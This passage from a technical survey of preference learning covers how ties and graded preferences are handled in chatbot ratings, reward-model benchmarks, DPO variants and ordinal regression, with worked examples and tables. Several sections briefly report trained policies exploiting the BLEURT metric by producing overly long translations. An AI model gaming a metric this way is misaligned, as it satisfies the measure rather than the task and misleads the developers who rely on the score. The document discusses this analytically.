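Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. The team had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. For example, two capable chatbots will usually both succeed when someone asks for a capital city. Even among the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

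There is still a good case for using draws, because they show how much a difference matters in practice. Suppose two chatbots each face the same opponent 100 times. The first wins 10, loses 5 and draws 85, while the second wins 60 and loses 40. Ignoring draws puts the first chatbot ahead, with 67% of decided votes against 60%. Counting each draw as half a win puts the second ahead, with 60% against 52.5%. A user who wants the chatbot that more often gives a noticeably better answer than the opponent should choose the second.

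The results for the four rating systems also suggest that part of the problem is how a system uses draws. TrueSkill gained least from ignoring draws, and it is the only one of the four with draws built into its model, which treats two performances within a set margin of each other as a draw. On the image votes, ignoring draws slightly lowered TrueSkill's accuracy at predicting the winners of decided votes, from 69.95% to 69.74%, though its accuracy over all votes rose a little.

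However, TrueSkill uses the same margin for every question, and the team's results suggest that it shouldn't. A system that assigned a higher probability of a draw to easy factual questions could adjust its ratings only slightly after those draws, and more after a draw on a question that usually produces a winner. Tang and colleagues recommend that future rating systems take the question into account, which would be better in the long term than discarding a third of the votes.

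### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most benchmarks for reward models have a single correct response per prompt, so they can't test whether a model gives equally good responses similar scores. RewardBench 2 tests this with its "Ties" subset, 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that each have several correct answers.

Malik and colleagues score this subset in two parts. The first checks whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.1, "violet" 3.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.5. It passes the first check because even "violet" scores higher than "brown", but it fails the second because the correct answers span 2.0 points and "violet" is only 0.5 above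 "brown". A policy trained on these rewards would gain four times as much reward from replacing "violet" with "red" as from replacing "brown" with "violet", so it might learn to answer "red" every time.

Scores on the Ties subset varied widely in 2025. Among the leading models, LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.6, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. The team's own reward models show that training data can greatly affect the score. When the team trained the same small Qwen model on different preference data, one dataset gave a score of 62.4, another gave 56.0, and the two combined gave 87.6. Combining them had a much smaller effect with most other starting models.

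A high Ties score may not make a reward model more useful for every purpose. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. Ties scores predicted the results less well than scores on most other subsets. The team's explanation is that those tests don't directly measure the skill that Ties measures. The second check is also irrelevant to choosing one response when any correct answer will do. It should matter more in reinforcement learning, where uneven rewards among correct answers can reduce the variety of the policy's answers.

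The ties in this subset are also much easier to judge than the ones annotators face. "Red" and "green" are clearly equally correct, whereas someone comparing the rice answers has to weigh precision against brevity. A reward model could do well on this subset and still arbitrarily score one good explanation far above another.

Some researchers leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) did so because it evaluates judges on sets with one chosen and three rejected responses, and the subset does not fit that format. The subset has only 102 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 cases, but it makes up a sixth of the overall score because the benchmark weights its six subsets equally. The table shows how the six leading models in Malik and colleagues' results would compare without the subset.

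| Model | Ties score | Overall score | Overall score without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 90.1 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B | 90.6 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

The top two keep their places, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B rises from sixth to third, and LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B falls from third to fifth.

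## Training on ties

When a judge calls the two rice answers equal, the developer can't use that label directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. The developer can discard the pair, pick a winner at random, count the tie as half a win for each answer, or switch to a model that includes ties as a third possible outcome.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 2 points above answer B, and a judge calls the pair a tie. If the developer discards the pair, it does nothing to reduce the margin. If the developer instead flips a coin to pick the winner, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12 (the slope of the loss at that margin) when A wins and down with a strength of 0.88 when B wins. These average to a downward push of 0.38, which is the push a half-and-half label gives every time.

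Coin flips and half-and-half labels therefore have the same effect on average, but coin flips add noise. The noise matters more if the developer trains on the same pairs several times, because the winner picked by the coin flip stays the same each time. The loss on one recorded win keeps falling as the margin grows, while the loss on a half-and-half label is lowest at a margin of zero. Including the pair twice with opposite winners is the same as using a half-and-half label with double weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* recommends labeling ties either randomly or both ways to make a model rely less on irrelevant features.

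Discarding ties also makes the remaining differences look larger than they do when each tie counts as half a win. If A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and 20 people call a tie, A wins 56% of the decided votes, but only 55% if ties count as half. The effect is largest where ties are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of chatbots on Arena with at least 200 decided votes and found that pairs with more ties tended to have smaller estimated margins (a correlation of −0.575). Among closely matched chatbots, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Tang and colleagues found only a weak link between draws and rating gaps, but they looked at individual votes, and averaging over many votes removes most of the variation between questions.

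### Two models with a third outcome

One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to imagine that the judge perceives the true margin, d, plus a random error, and picks A if the total is above zero. If the errors follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the chance of picking A is σ(d). In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a detection threshold, α. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than α in either direction:

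- P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
- P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

This is Luce's coffee drinker with random errors added. At α = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Davidson took a different route in 1970. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A winning rather than B are e^d. Rao and Kupper's threshold changes those odds, and Davidson wanted to keep them. He also required the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. The model follows in three steps:

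1. Give a win for A the weight e^(r_A) and a win for B the weight e^(r_B), so their ratio is e^d.
2. Give a tie the weight 2ν√(e^(r_A) × e^(r_B)), where ν (nu) controls how common ties are.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all three to get probabilities.

Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 (about 1.10) for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both models. The table shows each model's predictions at these settings.

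| Margin | Bradley–Terry: win, loss | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 |

As the margin between two responses grows, ties become rare faster under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson, because the tie probability is proportional to the product of the two responses' chances of winning under Rao–Kupper and to the square root of that product under Davidson. A tie is therefore stronger evidence under Rao–Kupper that the responses are close. At a margin of 2, a recorded tie pushes the margin towards zero with a strength of 0.67 under Rao–Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson, compared with 0.38 for a half-and-half label.

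At ν = 1, Davidson's model treats a tie much as a half-and-half label does. The three weights add up to a perfect square, so the chance that A wins is σ(d/2)², and the chance of a tie is 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). These would also be the chances if the judge voted twice, independently and with half the usual margin each time, and reported a tie whenever the votes split. The loss for a tie is then the loss for one vote each way, minus a constant. In DPO, the margin is proportional to β, so halving the margin is the same as halving β. DPO with Davidson's model at β = 0.8 therefore produces gradients exactly twice as large as ordinary DPO with half-and-half labels at β = 0.4, so a developer can model ties this way without a new loss.

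The setting that makes equal items tie half the time is a convenient assumption rather than an estimate from data. If the closely matched chatbots on Arena were equal items, their 21.1% tie rate would imply an α of about 0.43 for Rao–Kupper and a ν of 0.27 for Davidson. But two equally capable chatbots can give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, so equally good responses probably tie more than 21.1% of the time. A developer whose judges can call ties can estimate the setting from their judgments.

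### How ignoring ties biases the margin

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when judges behave as Rao and Kupper describe but have no tie option. They assume that a judge who would have called a tie flips a fair coin, so A's share of the forced choices is its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to those choices gives this margin:

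learned margin = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

Here d is the true margin and θ is e^α, so θ = 3 in the table above. The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so forced choices make differences look smaller than they are. With θ = 3, a true margin of 2 becomes 1.61. The error never exceeds log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 in this case. The relative error shrinks as the margin grows, from about 25% for very small margins to 19% at a margin of 2 and 12% at 4.

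Discarding ties can cause the opposite error. The next table shows the same reasoning applied to both models, assuming a true margin of 2 and enough judgments to rule out chance.

| What the developer does with ties | Learned margin if judges follow Rao–Kupper | Learned margin if judges follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Flips a coin, or splits the label | 1.61 | 1.00 |
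| Fits the correct three-outcome model | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Whether discarding ties is harmless thus depends on how judges call them. If judges follow Davidson's model, the decided votes already have the right odds. If they call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a detection threshold, the remaining votes come from pairs where the perceived difference happened to be large, so those votes exaggerate the margin.

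These biases may not matter much. None of them changes which of two responses has the higher reward, so they don't affect a developer who only picks the better response from a pair. Under Davidson's model, splitting the label halves every margin, and the developer can undo that by halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Rao–Kupper bias is harder to undo because it shrinks some margins more than others. As a result, no single set of rewards can fit every pair. If three responses have rewards spaced 2 points apart, forced choices imply a margin of 1.61 between neighbors and 3.51 between the first and last, but two margins of 1.61 add up to only about 3.2.

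Liu and colleagues propose correcting for the bias during training, so that developers can recover the true margins from existing datasets that contain no ties. The correction requires a value for θ, which developers can't estimate from forced choices. A learned margin of 1.61 could come from a true margin of 2 and θ = 3, or from a true margin of 1.61 and judges who never see a tie. Both cases produce the same labels, as Saravanan and colleagues proved in more general terms.

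Liu and colleagues argue that ties are common, citing Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, which another team had scored with ten reward models. For many pairs, the average margin between the two responses' scores was close to zero. In one such pair, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only asked what kind the user had in mind. A margin near zero could also mean that people disagree about which response is better, though this example looks like a tie.

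The team then used open-source language models to add ties to an existing preference dataset and trained on the result. The Rao–Kupper model consistently gave better results than Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is the lack of ties labeled by people. Model judges can call ties far more or far less often than people do, as Gemini and GPT-5.4 did in the advertising study, so the benefit might differ with human labels.

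### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues put both classical models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. They inferred all their ties from automatic scores instead of having judges declare them. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a small model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the human comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

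Each tied pair still had a nominal winner, which ordinary DPO used and the tie-aware versions ignored. The table shows the results for Chinese-to-English translation at the best value of β for each method. Drift is how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The last column shows the standard deviation of the margins on new tied pairs at β = 0.1.

| Training | Best BLEURT score | Drift at that score | Spread of margins on tied pairs |
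|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 0 | n/a |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

The first DPO row leaves out one run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long, which BLEURT failed to penalize.

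Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered the score by half a point, about a tenth of the total improvement. The tie-aware versions avoided this loss and scored as well as training on clear pairs alone, with less than half the drift. This makes sense because training on a tie teaches the policy to keep the margin at zero, which means keeping the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

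As the last column shows, the model trained only on clear pairs typically gave a new tied pair a margin of around 13 in one direction or the other. Under Bradley–Terry, a margin that large means near certainty about which response is better, so leaving ties out of training doesn't make the model neutral between tied responses.

Davidson's model at ν = 1 is equivalent to labelling each tie half-and-half, so comparing it with ordinary DPO in the same experiment shows how much harm came from naming a winner in each tie. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.4 scored 66.6 with a drift of 18.2, while Davidson's version at β = 0.8 scored 67.1 with a drift of 13.3. The two differ only in how they label ties and in the size of their gradients, which the training algorithm largely evens out. The harm therefore came from naming winners rather than from including the ties.

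The summarization results show the same pattern but are noisier, since they rest on 256 test summaries and a difference of several points could be chance. At β = 0.3, ordinary DPO beat the human-written summaries 63.7% of the time with clear pairs only and 58.6% with ties added. Reversing every tied pair's winner gave 60.9%, so the direction of those labels made little difference. The tie-aware versions, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, reached 68.0% and 68.8%. But comparing methods at one value of β overstates the advantage of the tie-aware versions. With the best β for each, Davidson and training on clear pairs alone both reached 71.5%. The advantage of modeling ties appears only at low drift. At a drift of 10 to 13, the tie-aware versions won about 68% of the time, against about 64% for clear pairs alone.

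On French-to-English translation, tested with a small dataset of about 800 pairs, the pattern partly reversed. BLEURT scores hardly differed, but on BLEU, an older measure that counts matching words and phrases, ordinary DPO with ties did as well as any method. Its best score was 39.1, compared with 38.9 for clear pairs alone, 37.8 for Davidson and 36.1 for Rao–Kupper. At larger values of β, the Rao–Kupper models produced translations 20% to 57% too long. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to models exploiting BLEURT. A tie model can't protect against flaws in the measure that defines the ties, since two long, repetitive translations with equal BLEURT scores count as equally good.

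In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues report gains over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. They defined ties differently for the two tasks. In translation, a pair counted as a tie if different quality measures ranked its two translations in different orders. In mathematics, they sampled eight solutions to each problem, and if all eight were correct, any two of them counted as a tie.

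These definitions match three of the reasons a judge may have no preference. Close scores suggest a difference too small to detect, conflicting measures suggest merits that are hard to weigh against each other, and two correct solutions are equal by the only criterion that counts. The same loss seems to help in all three cases, but the mathematics result may have a simpler explanation. If every sampled solution to a problem is correct, the problem can't supply a pair with one right and one wrong solution, so adding ties also adds problems that the model already solves. Chen and colleagues say that the gain comes from preserving correct answers, and another way of preserving them might work as well.

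Filtering explains much of the benefit in these experiments. Training on clear pairs alone is a form of filtering, and on the first translation test it produced the same best score as modeling the ties, though the policy drifted less when ties were modeled. A developer who wants only the highest score and doesn't mind the extra drift could discard the ties.

### Can a small judge with ties beat a large one without?

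*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, finds that small models allowed to declare ties can provide better training data than large language models or human experts forced to choose. The paper argues that every labeler has a "discriminative resolution limit", below which it can't tell two responses apart, and that many pairs in standard datasets fall below it. Forcing a verdict on those pairs adds noise. According to the paper, respecting a labeler's limit matters more than using a more capable labeler. The proposed method lets labelers declare ties and models those ties explicitly in the training objective.

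This would matter for the cost of feedback, but it's surprising, because a larger judge should still be better on the pairs with a clear winner. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs have a real difference and 400 are equal. A large judge, forced to choose, gets 540 of the 600 right. A small judge calls ties on all 400 equal pairs and on 200 of the others, and gets 340 of the 400 it decides right. On the 600 pairs with a real difference, right verdicts minus wrong ones come to 480 for the large judge and 280 for the small one. If the large judge's verdicts on the 400 equal pairs were unbiased coin flips, they would mostly cancel out, and its data should still contain more information about quality.

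The small judge's data could still train a better policy, for at least two reasons. The policy might memorize the large judge's arbitrary verdicts instead of averaging them out, as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest can happen. Or the verdicts might share a bias. If the large judge favored the longer response in 300 of the 400 equal pairs, the policy would get a net 200 labels favoring length that it would not get from the small judge's ties.

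In either case, the developer could also fix the problem by giving the large judge a tie option. Comparing a small judge that can call ties with a large one that can't changes the judge, the response options and the loss together. To separate their effects, a developer would need to train on each judge's labels three times, once with forced choices, once with ties discarded and once with ties modeled. The difference between the first two results shows the effect of filtering out ties, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of training on them. Ties matter more than capability only if switching a given judge from forced choices to ties improves results more than switching from the small judge to the large one in the same format.

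Filtering is a serious alternative explanation. If a small judge model declares a tie on every difficult pair, its remaining verdicts cover only the easy pairs, where it is reliable. Its data might then work well even if the developer discarded the ties. Human experts forced to pick a winner in every pair would look worse partly because their data includes the difficult pairs.

A weaker judge, which distinguishes responses less finely, also needs a larger threshold in Rao and Kupper's model of ties. At a true margin of 2, a judge with a threshold of 1.10 calls a tie 25% of the time, but one with a threshold of 3 does so 72% of the time, so the second judge's tie is much weaker evidence of equality. Training on the second judge's tie pushes a margin of 2 towards zero with a strength of 0.26 if the loss uses the correct threshold of 3, but 0.67 if it wrongly uses 1.10. The stronger push may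 teach the policy to ignore differences that the weaker judge failed to detect.

The second part of the method sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". None of the losses discussed so far can use this distinction, because they depend only on the margin. In DPO, a policy that makes both responses ten times as likely has the same margin as one that makes both a tenth as likely. Making both rice answers more likely would be fine, but it would be dangerous if both recommended leaving the rice on the counter for a week. A loss that used the extra label could raise the probability of both responses in a good pair and lower both in a bad one. *When Labelers Stay Silent* describes a similar aim for its objectives, which is to move the policy towards high-reward responses while avoiding unreliable updates that shift it arbitrarily.

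Ties between two bad responses are harder to train on than ties between two good ones. Making both bad responses less likely must make other responses more likely, and the label doesn't indicate which ones. Separating good ties from bad ones also requires an absolute standard, which brings back the problems of scoring one response at a time. For example, if the cut-off is in the middle of the scale, a model judge that scores most responses near the top would label nearly every tie "both good".

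A combined option, such as "Both bad / cannot judge" in the audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, would also cause trouble. The annotators in that audit had a reference answer, so they could often tell when both responses were wrong, but training on every use of the option as "both bad" would still teach the policy to avoid some responses that may have been good. Treating an abstention as an ordinary tie would pull the margin to zero on pairs the judge knew nothing about. Christiano and colleagues' approach separates ties from abstentions. It splits the label equally between the two responses for a tie and assigns no label for "can't tell".

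According to the paper, developers can also find ties in existing benchmarks without collecting new labels. One source is a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which stores a score for each response. But two responses with equal scores aren't necessarily equally good, as GPT-5's direct comparisons of such responses showed.

### Inferring ties from forced choices

If a dataset contains only winners and losers, a developer can try to guess which of the labels should have been ties. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let the policy make this guess during training. Each pair can be in one of three states: "clean" if the label is right, "flip" if it is backwards, and "tie" if it gives no useful direction. Their method has five steps:

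1. **Compute the margin.** This is the ordinary DPO margin, which is positive if the policy so far agrees with the label.
2. **Standardize it.** The method subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation, giving z.
3. **Weigh the three states.** A large positive z favors clean, a large negative z favors flip, and the score for a tie falls as z moves away from zero. The three weights add up to one.
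4. **Mix three losses.** The clean loss is the usual one, the flip loss reverses the label, and the tie loss pushes the margin towards zero.
5. **Limit the correction.** Training begins with ordinary DPO. Later, the method corrects a pair only to the extent that one state clearly outweighs the others.

Cho and colleagues compared the resulting policies with ones trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, their policies won 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged some of them instead, the method still came first, though on one of the two benchmarks it led the runner-up by only a quarter of a point.

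They also replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose original scores were equal. The method's advantage over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so it handles meaningless labels better. But the tie state may contribute little to this advantage. When the team removed it in a separate test on the original data, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell only from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

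The formulas suggest why. If the three states start with equal weight, a tie can get at most a third of the total, and only when z is zero. All three states are then equal, so the fifth step turns the correction off, and the most ambiguous pairs get the ordinary DPO loss. A higher starting weight for ties would change this, but in practice the weights on ties stayed small. On MultiPref, they rose in the right order but only slightly, averaging 8.1% for pairs on which annotators agreed, 9.0% for pairs on which they diverged and 10.0% for pairs that most called a tie.

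Standardizing the margin causes another problem. Margins generally rise during training, so their average is above zero, and a z of zero means that the margin is average, not that the policy has no preference. If the average and standard deviation are both 1, a pair on which the policy has no preference has a z of −1. With equal starting weights and the simplest scaling, the method would treat that pair as 79% flipped and only 11% tied, and would push the policy to prefer the rejected response.

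Cho and colleagues don't claim that the weights reveal the true state of a label. They count a pair as a tie if both responses are good, both are bad, or the policy has too little evidence to choose between them. They also recognize that a policy might confirm its own mistakes by reversing correct labels it has not yet learned. To check this, they reversed 20% of the labels. The flip weight ranked a reversed label above an unreversed one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for limiting damage from noisy data, but many correct labels still look reversed.

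Guessing better about individual pairs wouldn't solve the problem that Saravanan and colleagues identified. If half of users want the two-hour limit in the rice answer and half find it fussy, the margin will be near zero, and a method that infers ties from the margin will treat all the users as indifferent.

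## Training on the strength of a preference

Graded comparisons can help rank responses that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a third rice answer, C, gives the right number of days but never mentions cooling the rice. A judge finds A slightly better than B and much better than C. If these judgments reflect a single scale of quality, B must be better than C. If the judge had said only that A was better than each of the others, we couldn't tell how B and C ranked. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give a similar example and argue that reward models should generalize better if they learn the strength of preferences.

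### Ways to use a graded label

The simplest way to use preference strength is to discard weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3. Other methods keep the weak preferences and change the loss. In the table, d is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, and the settings are listed from the strongest preference to the weakest.

| Method | Loss for one label | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|
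| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | None |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −w log σ(d) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta introduced the margin method with Llama 2 in 2023 and dropped it for Llama 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. Researchers at Apple used soft labels, which treat a strong preference as nearly certain and a weak one as only slightly better than chance.

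The margin and scaled losses differ most when the reward model is badly wrong. If a judge calls a response much better but the model scores it 3 points below its rival, the ordinary loss pushes the gap between their scores up with a strength of 0.95, the margin loss with 1.00 and the scaled loss with 2.86. If the model already favors the right response by 1 point, the margin and scaled losses push about equally hard (0.88 and 0.81). Neither loss ever pushes the gap back down. A soft label does once the gap exceeds the value where its loss is lowest, which is 2.94 for p = 0.95 and 1.10 for p = 0.75.

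The choice of method can determine which response gets the higher reward. Suppose ten judges compare the rice answers. Four call A much better because of its two-hour limit, and six call B slightly better because it is quicker to read.

| Method | Margin in favor of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −0.41 |
| Margin (m = 3 and 1) | −0.40 |
| Soft label (p = 0.95 and 0.75) | 0.12 |
| Scaled (w = 3 and 1) | 0.69 |
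| Discard the weak labels | No upper limit |

B wins with the first two methods and A with the other three. Letting a strongly convinced minority outvote a mildly convinced majority makes sense if the minority has noticed a safety problem, but less sense if those four judges call everything "much better".

### Learning where each level begins

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers have to choose these settings by hand, and that none of the losses is derived from a model of how judges pick a level. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model assumes, like Rao and Kupper's, that the judge perceives the true margin plus a random error. Thresholds divide the perceived margins into levels, and training learns these thresholds together with the rewards.

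For example, a scale with five levels needs four thresholds, say −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. A judge calls A much better when the perceived margin is above 2.5, calls A slightly better when it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and calls a tie when it is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the true margin is d, the chance that the perceived margin falls below a threshold ζ (zeta) is σ(ζ − d), so the chance of each level is the difference between two such terms. When d is 1, the chance of a tie is σ(0.5 − 1) − σ(−0.5 − 1), or 0.38 − 0.18 = 0.20.

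| True margin | B much better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 62% |

With only one threshold on each side, this is Rao and Kupper's model. For the ten judges above, these thresholds give A a margin of 0.20.

A weak preference can now reduce a margin that has grown too large. If the reward model scores A three points above B and the judge calls A slightly better, the loss pulls the margin down with a strength of 0.55, whereas the ordinary loss would push it up slightly.

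When a model learns thresholds and rewards together, both can grow without limit. Once the model has placed every training pair in the right level, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss without changing any pair's level. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by adding a penalty on the squares of the thresholds.

They trained three small language models as reward models on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons, then tested how often each gave the better response a higher reward. The table averages the results over the three models and two datasets.

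| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds in each direction | 60.1% | 75.1% |

The symmetric ordinal model has the best averages, but it beat all three older methods in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The team ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be chance. One ordinal model has only three more thresholds than the other, yet their averages differ by more than 3 points, which is more than the symmetric model's lead over the best older method.

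Afsharrad and colleagues tested noisy labels by moving some or all of them one level up or down at random, except where a label was already at the end of the scale. Moving three quarters of the labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 80.8%, but moving all of them gave 84.6%, which also suggests large random variation in the results. The team concludes that the thresholds absorb annotators' systematic biases. But the moves were as likely to go up as down, so the experiment didn't imitate an annotator who consistently exaggerates. A move of one level also never turns a win for A into a win for B, so the result may show that a reward model can rank responses well as long as the labels' direction is right, even if their strength is noisy.

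The team also found that the ordinal model made fewer mistakes on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 against 433) and that its mistakes had smaller margins, averaging 0.5 instead of 3.8. The smaller margins are hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's rewards small. Developers choose how heavily to weight the reward in reinforcement learning, so the size of the wrong margins matters only relative to the size of the right ones.

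The ordinal model's clearest advantage is that it predicts the strength of a preference. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level (out of seven) 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Always answering "equal" would score about 22% and 55%, based on the distribution of labels in the full dataset. The team also added thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models, and these did worse than always answering "equal". That may be because the team fitted the thresholds to pairs the models had trained on.

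### When finer labels reduce error

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) take the soft-label approach and examine when it is justified. They give each label a number from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), with a tie at 0.5. They assume only that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers A.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. In a forced choice, judges should pick A 80% of the time. With a tie option, 60% of judges could pick A and 40% could choose a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, 80% could choose 0.75 and 20% could choose 1. All three formats average 0.8, so with unlimited data the reward model would learn the same thing from each.

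Finer formats give less noisy labels, which matters when data is limited. If the true value is 0.8 and judges use only the two levels nearest to it, the variance of a single label is 0.16 for the forced choice, 0.06 with ties and 0.01 with five levels. One five-level label is then as precise as the average of 16 forced choices.

The general proof starts from the fact that anyone can turn a graded label into a forced choice with a weighted coin:

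1. Take a graded label, such as 0.75.
2. Flip a coin that lands on A with that probability, and record the result as a forced choice.
3. The forced choices have the right average, so they are equivalent to graded labels with the coin's noise added.
4. The loss is linear in the label, so the noise doesn't change the average loss. It only gives the model more random variation to fit by accident.

Liu and colleagues measure this last risk with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit random signs attached to the training examples. They prove that this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with forced choices. Low complexity limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but the theorem doesn't predict how much accuracy a finer scale will add.

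The assumption is doubtful because how strongly one person prefers a response is different from how many people prefer it. If everyone finds A slightly better, 100% of people prefer A, but their labels average 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would make the labels fit the theory, but annotators would be predicting other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

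The setup of the team's experiments guaranteed that the assumption held. A large reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the team used these probabilities to generate labels in different formats. They trained two small reward models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench, averaging the results over five runs.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
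| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie. On new pairs from the training dataset, the formats differed by less than one percentage point.

Real forced choices may be less noisy than these simulated ones. The team adjusted the probabilities so that many fell between 0.6 and 0.7, to resemble the mild preferences in real datasets. For a pair at 0.65, the simulated judge picked the worse response 35% of the time. A real annotator who finds one response slightly better might pick it almost every time, in which case a tie option would remove less noise.

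A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs, so each added tie replaced a pair that had a winner.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
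| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The loss here measures how well the reward model's predictions match the large model's probabilities. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69. Without ties, both small models had a higher loss than that, although they usually ranked the responses correctly. Their margins must have been far too large, and adding ties corrected this.

Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties improve reward models. The evidence for this is weak for accuracy on RewardBench, where the results go up and down with no clear pattern. Still, replacing three quarters of the winners with ties did surprisingly little harm. Either the ties were informative, or 8,192 pairs with winners were already enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would show which explanation is right.

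### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

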